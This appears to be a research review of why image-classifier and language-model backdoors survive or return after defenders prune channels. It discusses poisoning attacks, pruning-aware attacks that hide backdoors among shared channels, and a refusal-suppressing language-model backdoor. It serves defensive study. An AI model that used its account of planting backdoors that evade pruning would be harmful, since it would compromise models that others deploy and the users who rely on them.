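# Survival and return of neural-network backdoors after the identified channels are pruned

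## Backdoors, channels and the finding that a few channels matter

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that assigns any input containing a particular pattern, the trigger, to a class chosen by an attacker, and does not affect other inputs. Attackers usually plant one by tampering with the training data. They can do this because many organisations train on data they did not collect, outsource the training, or download a finished model. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) considered a customer who outsources training and then tests the returned network on her own images. Her test does not reveal the backdoor, because a well-made backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary images.

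Research on removing backdoors has concentrated on convolutional networks that classify images. It has found that, in many cases, a defender can disable a small fraction of a network's internal components and stop the trigger from working, while the network still classifies ordinary images almost as well as before. This result is not enough to show that those components were the backdoor.

### How poisoned training creates a backdoor

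Wu and Wang (2021) give a typical case in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. The attack stamps a 3×3 black-and-white checkerboard in the bottom right corner of 5% of the images from each class except "plane" (class 0), 2,250 images in all, and relabels them "plane". Wu and Wang then trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, in the ordinary way. The network classified 93.73% of clean test images correctly and assigned 99.97% of images with the checkerboard to "plane".

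Nothing in the training procedure mentions the checkerboard. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average error, and a poisoned frog is an awkward case, since 4,750 other frogs carry the label "frog". What sets the 250 exceptions apart is nine pixels in a corner, and the poisoned ships and dogs have the same nine pixels. A feature that responds to the patch and raises the score for "plane" therefore fixes all 2,250 errors at once, at almost no cost elsewhere. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, express the attacker's aim as a single minimisation. With $\delta(x)$ for the image $x$ after the attacker adds the trigger, $y$ for the true label and $p$ for the target class, it reads

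$$\theta_{\mathrm{bd}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big) + \ell\big(f(\delta(x_i);\theta),\,p\big)\Big]$$

where $f$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights and $\ell$ the error on one image. The first term is ordinary training. The second is the backdoor, and in practice it covers only the few images that the attacker has poisoned.

The checkerboard attack is called BadNets, and three other triggers recur in the literature. One is the Blended attack, which replaces an image $x$ with $\alpha t + (1-\alpha)x$, where $t$ is a pattern the size of the image, so every pixel changes a little. Wu and Wang used random noise for $t$ with $\alpha = 0.2$, while Iwahana and colleagues used a Hello Kitty picture with the same $\alpha$, so results for "Blended" in different papers may come from different triggers.

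The sample-specific backdoor attack (SSBA) uses an encoder-decoder network to produce a different trigger for each image (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*).

The label-consistent or clean-label attack (LC; some papers write CLB or CLA) changes no labels, because the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. In Wu and Wang's version, 80% of the plane images get checkerboards in all four corners and a small computed distortion that makes the plane hard to recognise. The checkerboards are then the easiest feature for the network to associate with "plane". At test time, adding them to an image from another class, such as a frog, makes the network classify it as a plane, with a success rate of 99.94%.

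### What researchers measure, and on what

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If the target class is "plane", images of planes are excluded because classifying them as planes is correct. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

ASR can be misleading without clean accuracy, and vice versa. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) reports that pruning only a small number of neurons while estimating their importance can push both to near zero. In that case, the backdoor fails only because the whole network does. A high ASR can also mislead. In one test by Iwahana and colleagues, pruning left a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 10.23% and an ASR of 100%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network that labelled practically every image "plane", with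 or without the trigger, would produce these results.

Most of these studies prune channels. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces one map of responses, called a feature map or channel. Many papers call a channel a "neuron"; Liu and colleagues note that by pruning a neuron they mean removing one output channel. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, compared with 11 million weights, which makes searching over neurons practical even with few images. Pruning a channel disables it, usually by setting a scale or a weight to zero, and leaves the weights of every other channel unchanged. Purification is the broader term for trying to remove a backdoor from a trained model, by pruning or by fine-tuning (further training, normally on clean images).

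To see which channels respond to a trigger, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced the trigger-activated change, or TAC. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of test images,

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\big\|_2$$

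where $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's feature map for image $x$. One runs each image through the network twice, with and without the trigger, takes the length of the difference between the two feature maps, and averages over images.

Suppose there are two images and two channels, and the trigger changes only one position in each feature map. The values at that position might be:

| | Image 1, clean → triggered | Image 2, clean → triggered | TAC | Average signed change |
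|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 0 → 6 | 1 → 5 | (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 | +5 |
| Channel B | 3 → 2 | 2 → 3 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 | 0 |

Channel A barely activates until the trigger appears, so it is the obvious candidate for a backdoor channel. The last column follows Iwahana and colleagues, who use the same name for the signed difference, triggered minus clean. Under their definition, opposite changes cancel, and in channel B they cancel completely.

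A defender cannot compute TAC because it requires the trigger. TAC also measures only how strongly a channel responds to the trigger, not how that response affects the network's output, so a channel can score high even if later layers discard the response.

### Choosing channels without knowing the trigger

Practical defences need some stand-in for TAC, and the three best-known pruning methods use quite different ones.

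Fine-Pruning, from Liu and colleagues, targets channels that are inactive on clean data. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer, and prunes channels, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a set limit. The defender then fine-tunes the network on clean images.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), from Wu and Wang, looks for channels that are sensitive to changes in their own weights. It scales each channel's weights and bias up or down by at most a set fraction (40% in the main experiments), choosing the combination that most increases the error on clean images. In a backdoored network, this tends to make ordinary images get classified as "planes" even without a trigger. ANP then learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each channel to keep the error low both with and without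 these changes, and prunes the channels whose value is below 0.2.

Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP), from Zheng and colleagues, needs no images. It uses the weights to compute an upper bound on each channel's Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the channel's output can move for a given change in the input. Zheng and colleagues reason that a channel that detects a small patch must be unusually sensitive, so within each layer CLP prunes the channels whose bound exceeds the layer's mean by more than $u$ standard deviations, with $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10.

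Researchers disagree about how well these stand-ins track TAC. Zheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between their bound and TAC in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues examined existing methods and report that the channels those methods select often agree poorly with TAC.

### How few channels, and how far the success rate falls

Against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, ANP pruned 233 of ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons, just under 5%. ASR fell from 100% to 0.46%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.82% to 93.44%. The defence in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) ranks neurons by their average contribution to the backdoor and prunes about 1% of them. The choice of channels matters more than the number pruned. When Wu and Wang made ANP search more thoroughly for harmful perturbations, with the same 40% limit on their size, it pruned 296 neurons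 but left ASR at 31.34%.

CLP lowered the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.72% to 2.81% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it lowered the ASR of SSBA from 99.78% to 0.42%. This is a little surprising because SSBA gives every image its own trigger, and it suggests that the different triggers act through some of the same channels.

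Fine-Pruning often appears in the same list, but its original results do not show that a few channels matter. Pruning alone cut ASR from 99% to 0% on face recognition and from 77% to 13% on spoken digits, but only after removing 68% to 82% of the channels in the last convolutional layer. Liu and colleagues explain that the first channels pruned are active for neither clean nor triggered inputs, so the number removed is weak evidence of how many the backdoor used.

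All of these figures come from the papers that introduced the methods. Iwahana and colleagues reran three of the methods on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, partly with other triggers and settings, and found average ASRs of 19.57% after Fine-Pruning, 29.33% after CLP and 49.34% after ANP. So pruning is less dependable than the original papers suggest. The successes are still more useful for studying where a backdoor resides, because a failure may only mean that the defender picked the wrong channels, while a success from pruning 5% of them needs an explanation.

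### Two readings of the same fall

One explanation, the whole-computation reading, is that the pruned channels both detect the trigger and produce the wrong output, so nothing of the backdoor remains without them. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* comes close to this reading in stating that a small portion of neurons act as backdoor neurons and that pruning them removes the backdoor behaviour. The alternative, the bottleneck reading, is that the pruned channels are one narrow part of a wider computation. Many earlier channels help recognise the trigger and many later ones turn that signal into "plane", but so few channels carry the signal in between that pruning them blocks it.

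A fall in ASR does not distinguish between these possibilities. The network's score for "plane" can be written as $z(x) = r(x) + g(h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the pruned channels, $g$ is what later layers compute from it (with $g(0) = 0$), and $r(x)$ is the rest of the score. Pruning sets $h$ to zero and leaves $r(x)$. The pruned channels may have detected the checkerboard themselves or only combined the outputs of fifty earlier channels, and $g$ may be one strong weight or a long chain of layers. In each case, pruning removes the extra score and the network no longer classifies the triggered frog as a plane. ASR is the same in all of these cases because it depends only on the final output.

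Taken literally, the whole-computation reading is too strong for any cut confined to one layer. Channels in the last convolutional layer receive the output of earlier layers rather than pixels, so part of detecting a patch must happen in those earlier layers. Dunnett and colleagues use a related idea in their defence, which treats most components as a backbone shared by the clean task and the backdoor. A defender of the reading can fairly reply that the shared part consists of general-purpose features, such as edge and corner detectors, which any network trained on photographs would have. The disagreement is then about whether anything specific to the backdoor remains outside the pruned channels.

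In their smallest experiment, Wu and Wang planted a backdoor in a network with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and an output layer, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Pruning 2 of the 48 convolutional neurons, both in the second layer, reduced ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. When they restricted ANP to the fully connected layer, which comes next, it pruned 150 of 512 neurons and still left ASR at 4.42%, with clean accuracy down to 92.48%. This hints at a bottleneck, because the same backdoor seems to depend on few neurons in one layer and many in the next. But ANP may be poor at selecting neurons in fully connected layers, and Wu and Wang suggest another explanation, that the neurons most related to a simple trigger tend to lie in the early layers.

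Another hint that part of a backdoor can survive comes from whether triggered images regain their correct class. If nothing of the backdoor remained, one would expect the model to classify a triggered frog image as a frog again, rather than as a plane. Dunnett and colleagues measured this recovery separately from ASR, over 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. With ten clean images per class, Fine-Pruning left a median ASR of 6.0%, but its median score for failed recovery was 56.1, where zero is ideal. Evidently, many triggered images were no longer classified as the target class but were still misclassified. Remnants of the backdoor could cause this, but so could damage from pruning and fine-tuning, or a trigger that obscures part of the image.

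The readings differ on how easily the pruned network could relearn the backdoor. If the pruned channels were the whole computation, it should relearn the backdoor no more easily than a network that never had it. If they were a bottleneck, most of the computation remains, and brief retraining on a few poisoned images might only have to open another path through the network.

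## What pruning a channel removes and what it leaves in place

A common way to prune a channel is to set a single number to zero, which leaves the weights of the filter that produces the channel unchanged. In the last two convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, each filter has 4,608 weights (3×3 for each of 512 input channels). How much of the backdoor pruning removes depends on which number the defender sets to zero and on the parts of the network around the channel.

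### A triggered image in a residual block

ResNet-18 consists mostly of residual blocks. Each block has two convolutional layers and a skip connection, which carries the block's input around both layers and adds it to their result. Suppose a frog with the checkerboard in its corner reaches such a block as a stack of feature maps $h$. For channel $k$, the first half of the block computes

$$u_k = W_k * h, \qquad v_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{u_k-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k, \qquad a_k=\max(0,\,v_k)$$

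The first half of the block convolves the input with the channel's filter $W_k$, then applies batch normalisation and ReLU. Batch normalisation subtracts the channel's average $\mu_k$, divides by roughly its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ (the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero), multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma_k$ and adds a learned shift $\beta_k$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second half applies another convolution and batch normalisation, then adds the skip connection's contribution $s_j$ to the result $v'_j$ before applying ReLU, so output channel $j$ is $y_j = \max(0,\,v'_j + s_j)$.

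Setting $\gamma_k$ to zero makes the channel output $\max(0,\beta_k)$ at every position of every image, so it no longer carries any information about the checkerboard. Earlier layers do not depend on later ones, so the input $h$ stays the same, and any earlier channel that responded to the checkerboard still responds just as strongly. The pruned channel's filter still produces the same $u_k$, but the multiplication by zero discards it. The other channels in the layer still apply their own filters to the same $h$, so their outputs do not change. Later layers keep all their weights, including the ones that turned $a_k$ into a higher score for "plane", but they now receive a constant from this channel.

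Pruning at the second batch normalisation leaves still more in place. A channel pruned there outputs $\max(0,\,\beta'_j+s_j)$, so any trigger signal that earlier blocks have put into channel $j$ continues along the skip connection. Defences do prune at this point. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method (RNP) that finds backdoor channels by making the network forget clean images and then recovering its accuracy. The released code includes a log from a run on a ResNet-18 with a checkerboard backdoor. The log lists one channel at each of 19 pruning steps. Fifteen of those channels are at the second batch normalisation of a block, including nine in the final block.

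Researchers who prune networks to make them smaller also have to deal with skip connections. Gao (2019), in *VACL Variance-Aware Cross-Layer Regularization for Pruning Deep Residual Networks*, grouped layers joined by skip connections and constrained them together. RNP gives each channel of each batch normalisation layer its own mask value, so it can prune a channel in one block and keep the channel that feeds it through the skip connection.

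### A toy network with ten detectors and a gate

In a hypothetical network, ten channels each output 1 if the checkerboard is present and 0 if it is not. A later channel, the gate, adds up their outputs, subtracts 8 and applies ReLU. The network multiplies the gate's output by a weight of 6 and adds the result to the logit for "plane" (a logit is a class's raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities). Without the gate's contribution, an image of a frog has a "frog" logit 10 points higher than its "plane" logit.

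| | Sum of detectors | Gate output | Added to "plane" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | 0 | 0 | 0 | "frog", by 10 |
| Triggered frog | 10 | 2 | 12 | "plane", by 2 |
| Triggered frog, gate pruned | 10 | 0 | 0 | "frog", by 10 |
| Triggered frog, one detector pruned | 9 | 1 | 6 | "frog", by 4 |

Pruning the gate lowers ASR from 100% to 0%. It does not reduce clean accuracy, because the gate was already at zero on clean images. The backdoor's other ten channels, the detectors, still output 1 when the checkerboard appears, and their TAC is unchanged.

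The last row shows that removing any one detector also stops the backdoor. Eleven different single-channel cuts therefore bring ASR to zero, and each leaves the other ten channels in place. A successful cut shows that the backdoor needed that channel, but not how many others it needed. If the gate's weight were 12 instead of 6, the network could lose any one detector and still output "plane" (1 × 12 is more than 10), and the gate would be the only single channel whose removal stopped the backdoor.

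The toy also shows why ASR can fall so suddenly. The gate has to output more than 10/6, or about 1.67, to change the classification. Weakening its output from 2 to 1.7 leaves ASR at 100%, and weakening it to 1.6 brings ASR to zero. In a trained network the margin differs from image to image, which softens the fall, but the log from Li and colleagues still has a steep stretch:

| Channels pruned | ASR | Clean accuracy |
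|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 12 | 99.86% | 93.47% |
| 18 | 98.76% | 93.38% |
| 21 | 47.96% | 93.40% |
| 24 | 6.61% | 92.80% |
| 32 | 1.72% | 92.77% |

The first 12 channels appear to have contributed to the backdoor, although pruning them changed few classifications. The log shows that the average loss on triggered images, measured against the target class, rose from 0.0001 to 0.0122 as they were pruned, so the network had become less certain of the target class.

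One of the channels pruned around the steep stretch belongs to the network's first batch normalisation. A method that prunes across all layers can therefore remove early detectors as well as late gates, and only channels before the earliest cut are certain to behave as they did. Published methods often cut in several places, unlike the single cut in the toy.

A single channel could replace the eleven toy channels. Its filter covers the nine pixels of the checkerboard, and it outputs 2 when they match and 0 otherwise. With the same weight of 6, it adds the same 12 points to "plane". This network has the same ASR and also loses its backdoor when a defender prunes the channel. It has no separate detectors that could survive, so whether anything survives depends on how the defender prunes.

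### Three ways to disable a channel

One way to prune a channel is to set its batch-normalisation scale to zero but leave it as a parameter that later training can change. Another is to multiply the channel's output by a mask, a factor of zero that training cannot change. The most drastic is to delete the channel, which leaves a smaller network.

Deleting a channel removes more than its filter. The Torch-Pruning library works out which other parameters must be removed with it, according to its project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In the page's example, a user removes three of the 64 channels of a 7×7 convolution. The library deletes 441 filter weights (147 per channel) and six batch-normalisation entries (a scale and a shift per channel). Any later convolution must also lose the weights it applied to the deleted channels, or the shapes no longer match.

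| | Channel's output | Channel's filter | Can this channel return in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale set to zero, trainable | A constant that depends on the shift | Kept | Often |
| Fixed mask after batch normalisation | Zero | Kept | No, while the mask stays |
| Deleted | None | Gone | No |

A fixed mask and a deletion give the same classifications if the mask covers the shift as well as the scaled signal, but lifting the mask restores the channel. Further training sends no gradient to a filter behind a fixed mask, although weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can still erode it. In the toy network with the gate, all three options leave the ten detectors unchanged.

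### What the published defences set to zero

Dunnett and colleagues write that most pruning methods in practice apply their masks to the activation maps rather than the parameters. This describes how a method searches for channels, but the method may alter the returned model in a different way. The RNP code gives every channel an extra mask parameter during the search and trains only those masks. It then discards that copy of the network, reloads the original backdoored model, and writes 0.0 into the batch-normalisation scale of each selected channel. It leaves the shift and the filter unchanged and does not mark the zero as permanent.

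ANP appears to work the same way. Wu and Wang define pruning a neuron as setting its weights to zero while always keeping its bias, the constant added to its output, to avoid extra harm to clean accuracy. In networks with batch normalisation, they perturbed the scales and shifts instead of the weights and biases, because the normalisation would otherwise cancel the perturbations, and they changed the masks similarly. Combined with their definition, this means that pruning sets the scale to zero and keeps the shift. The RNP code does this, and its acknowledgements list ANP's released code as one of the two codebases it reproduces.

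Zheng and colleagues define pruning in CLP as multiplying a filter's weights by a mask of zeros in a network whose architecture does not change. They treat the convolution and its batch normalisation as one linear layer, and their mask covers only the weights of that layer. The constant term therefore remains, but it is a different constant from the one ANP leaves:

$$\text{zero the scale: } \beta_k \qquad\qquad \text{zero the combined weights: } \beta_k-\frac{\gamma_k\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}$$

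If pruning sets the scale to zero, a channel with $\gamma_k = 2$, $\mu_k = 3$, $\beta_k = 1$ and a denominator of 1.5 outputs 1 at every position of every image. If pruning instead sets the combined weights to zero, the remaining constant is 1 − 4 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Both versions count as pruned despite their different outputs, and neither carries any trigger signal. Some code avoids this difference by removing both the scale and the shift. For example, a script in a PyTorch forum thread titled *IndexError* multiplies them by the same mask.

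Many comparisons of defences use BackdoorBench, a toolkit that reimplements them in one framework. BackdoorBench's *packages of attack and defense* lists separate modules for ANP, CLP, RNP and Fine-Pruning. The outline of the CLP module in *defense.clp* describes the pruning step only as pruning according to an estimate of TAC, without specifying which parameters are set to zero. Two studies reporting results for "CLP" could therefore be testing slightly different pruned networks. This probably makes little difference to ASR immediately after pruning.

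The leftover constant raises or lowers class scores on all images alike, so it can make a network more or less likely to predict the target class. *Exploring Gradient Flow Based Saliency for DNN Model Compression* (2021) takes this constant into account by estimating a channel's importance from its scale and shift together, because the batch normalisation and the ReLU after it both affect the channel's influence. A bias and a shift are also largely interchangeable. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) describes how to convert a convolution with a bias into a nearly equivalent one with batch normalisation, by dropping the bias and choosing a suitable scale and shift.

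### Why a zeroed scale can grow back

Training changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. Write $\hat u_k$ for the normalised signal $(u_k-\mu_k)/\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}$. Then the gradient for the scale, summed over images and positions, is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \gamma_k}=\sum \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_k}\,\hat u_k$$

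The scale $\gamma_k$ is not a factor on the right-hand side, so its gradient can be nonzero even when the scale is zero. The signal $\hat u_k$ is intact because the filter is. If a larger output from this channel would lower the loss, the next training step moves the scale away from zero, which reconnects the old filter to the rest of the network. The filter's gradient does contain $\gamma_k$ as a factor, so the loss does not change the filter in that first step.

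ReLU can prevent this recovery because it passes no gradient where its input is negative. Inside a block, a channel with a zeroed scale has $v_k=\beta_k$ everywhere. If the shift $\beta_k$ is positive, the scale can recover. If it is negative, neither the scale nor the shift receives any gradient, and the channel stays off. The same happens when both are zero, because PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero. A channel that is inactive on clean images probably has a negative shift, so some of the most typical backdoor channels inside a block may be unable to return this way.

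This obstacle is much weaker at the second batch normalisation of a block, because the skip connection adds $s_j$ before ReLU. The gradient passes wherever $\beta'_j+s_j$ is positive, even if the shift $\beta'_j$ alone is negative. Most of the channels named in the RNP log are at this second batch normalisation.

What the scale grows back towards depends on the training images. Clean images push it up only if the channel also helps to classify them, but a channel that comes back for this reason brings its response to the trigger with it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, report that ordinary fine-tuning on clean images can unintentionally bring the backdoor back. Their own defence sets selected weights inside a filter to zero and leaves them trainable, so part of the old filter is lost and has to be learned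 again. They note that the channels they select may also contribute to clean accuracy. To discourage a return, they fine-tune with an added penalty on the size of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}+\lambda\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}\|_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one comparison against BadNets on CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning, which prunes and then fine-tunes, ended with an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.13%, while fine-tuning without pruning ended at 1.48%. Channels may have come back after pruning, or Fine-Pruning may have missed the important ones. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations because it gives only the final figures.

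Neither ANP nor CLP requires fine-tuning after pruning, so in their basic form the zeroed parameters stay at zero. They can change if somebody trains the purified model further, as a defender might to recover accuracy or a researcher might to see how quickly the backdoor returns. In the toy network, one channel was the whole backdoor. If the defender deleted that channel, further training on poisoned images would have to build a checkerboard filter from scratch. If the defender only zeroed the channel's scale and the shift was positive, the filter would still match the checkerboard, and training would mainly have to change the scale, which is a single number. The backdoor could then return quickly even though the whole-computation reading was correct for this network. Fast relearning is therefore evidence for a bottleneck only when the pruned channels cannot come back, which a fixed mask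 or a deletion guarantees.

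## Backdoors that survive the pruning itself

Some backdoors keep working after pruning, without any retraining. Liu and colleagues described one in the 2018 paper that proposed Fine-Pruning. They considered how an attacker who expected pruning would respond, and built what they called a pruning-aware attack.

### Hiding the backdoor among channels that clean images use

Fine-Pruning removes the least active channels first, so it works when the backdoor occupies channels that stay idle on ordinary images. Liu and colleagues saw such channels clearly in their face-recognition network. In the pruning-aware attack, the attacker trains the backdoor into the channels that the clean task uses and leaves the idle ones in place as decoys. After this attack, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of the face network stayed dormant on both clean and triggered images. Clean and triggered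 inputs activated the same 15% of neurons in the speech network and the same 3% in the traffic-sign network.

If a defender prunes channels from least to most active, she removes decoys first, which has no effect. By the time she reaches the channels that carry the backdoor, she is also removing channels that the clean task needs. In the face network, ASR fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech network, pruning could still reduce ASR to 13%, but clean accuracy fell by 55 points, compared with 4 points against the ordinary backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, clean accuracy fell and the attack kept working.

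Liu and colleagues suggest two ways that one channel could serve both clean images and the backdoor. The trigger could suppress channels that clean images activate, or it could change how strongly a channel responds. The second is possible because a ReLU's output has no upper limit and later layers can react differently to weak and strong responses.

They also argued that sharing channels exposes the backdoor to fine-tuning. Training on clean images changes only the neurons that clean images activate, so it should leave a backdoor in idle channels alone and disturb one in shared channels. Their results for ASR were:

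| Task | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign figures look worse partly because that attack has no target class, so any misclassification of a triggered sign counts as a success.

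The combination worked well as a defence, but the table gives mixed support to the argument about shared channels. The traffic-sign results fit the argument, because fine-tuning alone did much more damage to the pruning-aware backdoor than to the ordinary one. But in the face network fine-tuning also eliminated the ordinary backdoor, which the argument predicts should survive, and in the speech network it worked slightly less well on the pruning-aware backdoor than on the ordinary one. If pruning removed only decoys, it should also have added little to fine-tuning, yet in the speech network the pruning-aware backdoor's ASR was 52% after fine-tuning alone and 0% after the combination. Either pruning removed more than the decoys, or removing the decoys changed how the rest of the network trained.

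### A clean-label backdoor in spiking networks

A spiking network passes information between neurons as discrete pulses over time. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in spiking networks that classify recordings from event cameras, which record each brightness change at a pixel as an event instead of taking full frames. Their trigger changes only the timing of the events. One version squeezes the whole recording into a short burst without changing the number of events at any pixel. The attack is clean-label, meaning that every triggered training recording keeps its correct label.

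They tested a convolutional network and a transformer on three datasets, with three training runs for each combination. They applied only the pruning stage of Fine-Pruning. They ranked the neurons in the penultimate layer by average firing rate on 2,000 clean recordings, pruned about 1% of the layer at a time, and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by 4 points. The attack success rate (ASR) did not change in three of the six combinations. In the other three it fell by 0.12, 0.25 and 0.28 (on a scale from 0 to 1), with standard errors of 0.11, 0.14 and 0.27, so these drops may be noise.

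Riaño and colleagues argue that pruning fails because a clean-label attacker never modifies the weights directly. In their account, the network therefore has to learn the trigger with neurons that already process clean recordings, which leaves no dormant neurons for pruning to remove.

The experiment does not really test this. Pruning by firing rate failed, but it would be expected to fail either if the neurons were shared or if the backdoor were spread across the layer. The argument should also apply to an attacker who relabels training images, since that attacker doesn't touch the weights either, yet Liu and colleagues found dormant backdoor neurons after that kind of poisoning. A proper test would measure how far the neurons that respond to the trigger overlap with those that clean recordings need, or would repeat the experiment with the same trigger and relabelled recordings. Riaño and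 colleagues report neither. They also don't report how many neurons they had pruned when they reached the 4-point limit, so the backdoor may have survived the loss of only a few.

In an earlier study, *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) attacked spiking networks with relabelled recordings and pruned up to 80% of the last convolutional layer. Pruning alone failed there too. ASR stayed high, in some cases while clean accuracy fell drastically. This suggests that the backdoor does not need clean labels to survive pruning, though the comparison is loose because the triggers and the pruned layer differ. One passage in *Sneaky Spikes* also describes pruning the *most* active neurons, the reverse of the order in Fine-Pruning, which could explain the loss of accuracy by itself.

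In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño and colleagues also tried to detect the poisoned training recordings from the firing rates of the same penultimate layer, by flagging samples that stood out along the main direction of variation. In the convolutional network trained on N-MNIST (handwritten digits seen by an event camera), this caught all of the recordings with the burst trigger at a false-positive rate of 1%, yet pruning that layer had no effect on ASR. This complicates the explanation, because the trigger does leave a distinctive pattern in the layer. The pruning order was based only on clean recordings, so it could not reflect that pattern. Ranking neurons using the trigger might have identified some that the clean task can spare.

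Riaño and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, but they expected it to restore clean accuracy and leave the backdoor in place. Liu and colleagues' reasoning implies the opposite if the neurons are shared. Abad and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean recordings could sharply reduce ASR in spiking networks even without pruning, although it may fail against moving triggers.

### Refusal and sentiment backdoors in language models

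In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked whether pruning can separate a backdoor from a language model's general abilities. They expected it could, because a model learns its general abilities from huge amounts of varied text and a backdoor from a small, narrow dataset. One of their backdoors suppresses refusals, so that the model complies with harmful requests when the trigger is in the prompt. Another makes the model's answers strongly negative in tone. ASR here is the share of triggered prompts that produce the intended behaviour. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25.

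Removing half of the attention heads lowered the refusal-suppression backdoor's average ASR from about 21% to about 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers lowered it to about 7%. The pruned models scored 0.43 to 0.45 on MMLU, roughly three quarters of the original score. Pruning at the same level lowered the sentiment backdoor's ASR from 46% to about 26% and MMLU from 0.58 to about 0.44. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor occupies a sparser circuit than general ability does, and that the sentiment backdoor is at least as widely distributed as general ability.

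The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the fall in general ability from 0.58 to 0.44 is a loss of about 42% of the score above chance. The sentiment backdoor lost about 43% of its ASR, and the refusal backdoor lost between 52% and 67%. The refusal backdoor was therefore more fragile than general ability, but not by a wide margin.

The scoring could also explain part of the gap. A refusal attack counts as successful only if the model writes an answer that carries out the harmful request, and a damaged model may fail to do this even when it no longer refuses. Producing negative-sounding text takes less skill. At 90% sparsity, the sentiment ASR rose to between 61% and 81% while MMLU fell to chance. Hughes and colleagues read this as the backdoor persisting and sometimes growing stronger, but they don't report the pruned models' ASR on prompts without the trigger. If a broken model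 produces text that the judge scores as negative whatever the prompt, the high ASR is weak evidence that the backdoor survived.

The five pruning strategies removed attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights (chosen across the whole model or within each layer) or random weights. None involved searching for backdoor components, so the results show how well each backdoor withstands general damage, which is only indirect evidence of its location.

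### Three reasons for survival

A high ASR after pruning can mean that the selection rule missed the right channels, that the backdoor shares its channels with clean features, or that it is spread over a large part of the network. A researcher who knows the trigger can try to distinguish these cases by pruning channels in order of their TAC. If the original rule missed the right channels, ASR should now fall quickly with little loss of clean accuracy. If the channels are shared, clean accuracy should fall along with ASR. If the backdoor is widespread, ASR should fall only after many channels have been pruned. The test is imperfect because TAC does not measure a channel's effect on the output.

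Pruning can miss the channels that carry a backdoor. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) show this in *DF-LoGiT* with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. They inserted the backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. A single neuron in the first block acts as a gate that opens when at least two of three trigger patches are present. After they applied Fine-Pruning across all 12 blocks, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 92.51% with two patches and 100% with three. The gate neurons are among the most active in their layers on clean images, so a method that prunes inactive neurons is unlikely to remove them. When Shen and colleagues disabled the first-block gate, ASR fell to 0.01% and 0%, and average clean accuracy stayed at about 78%.

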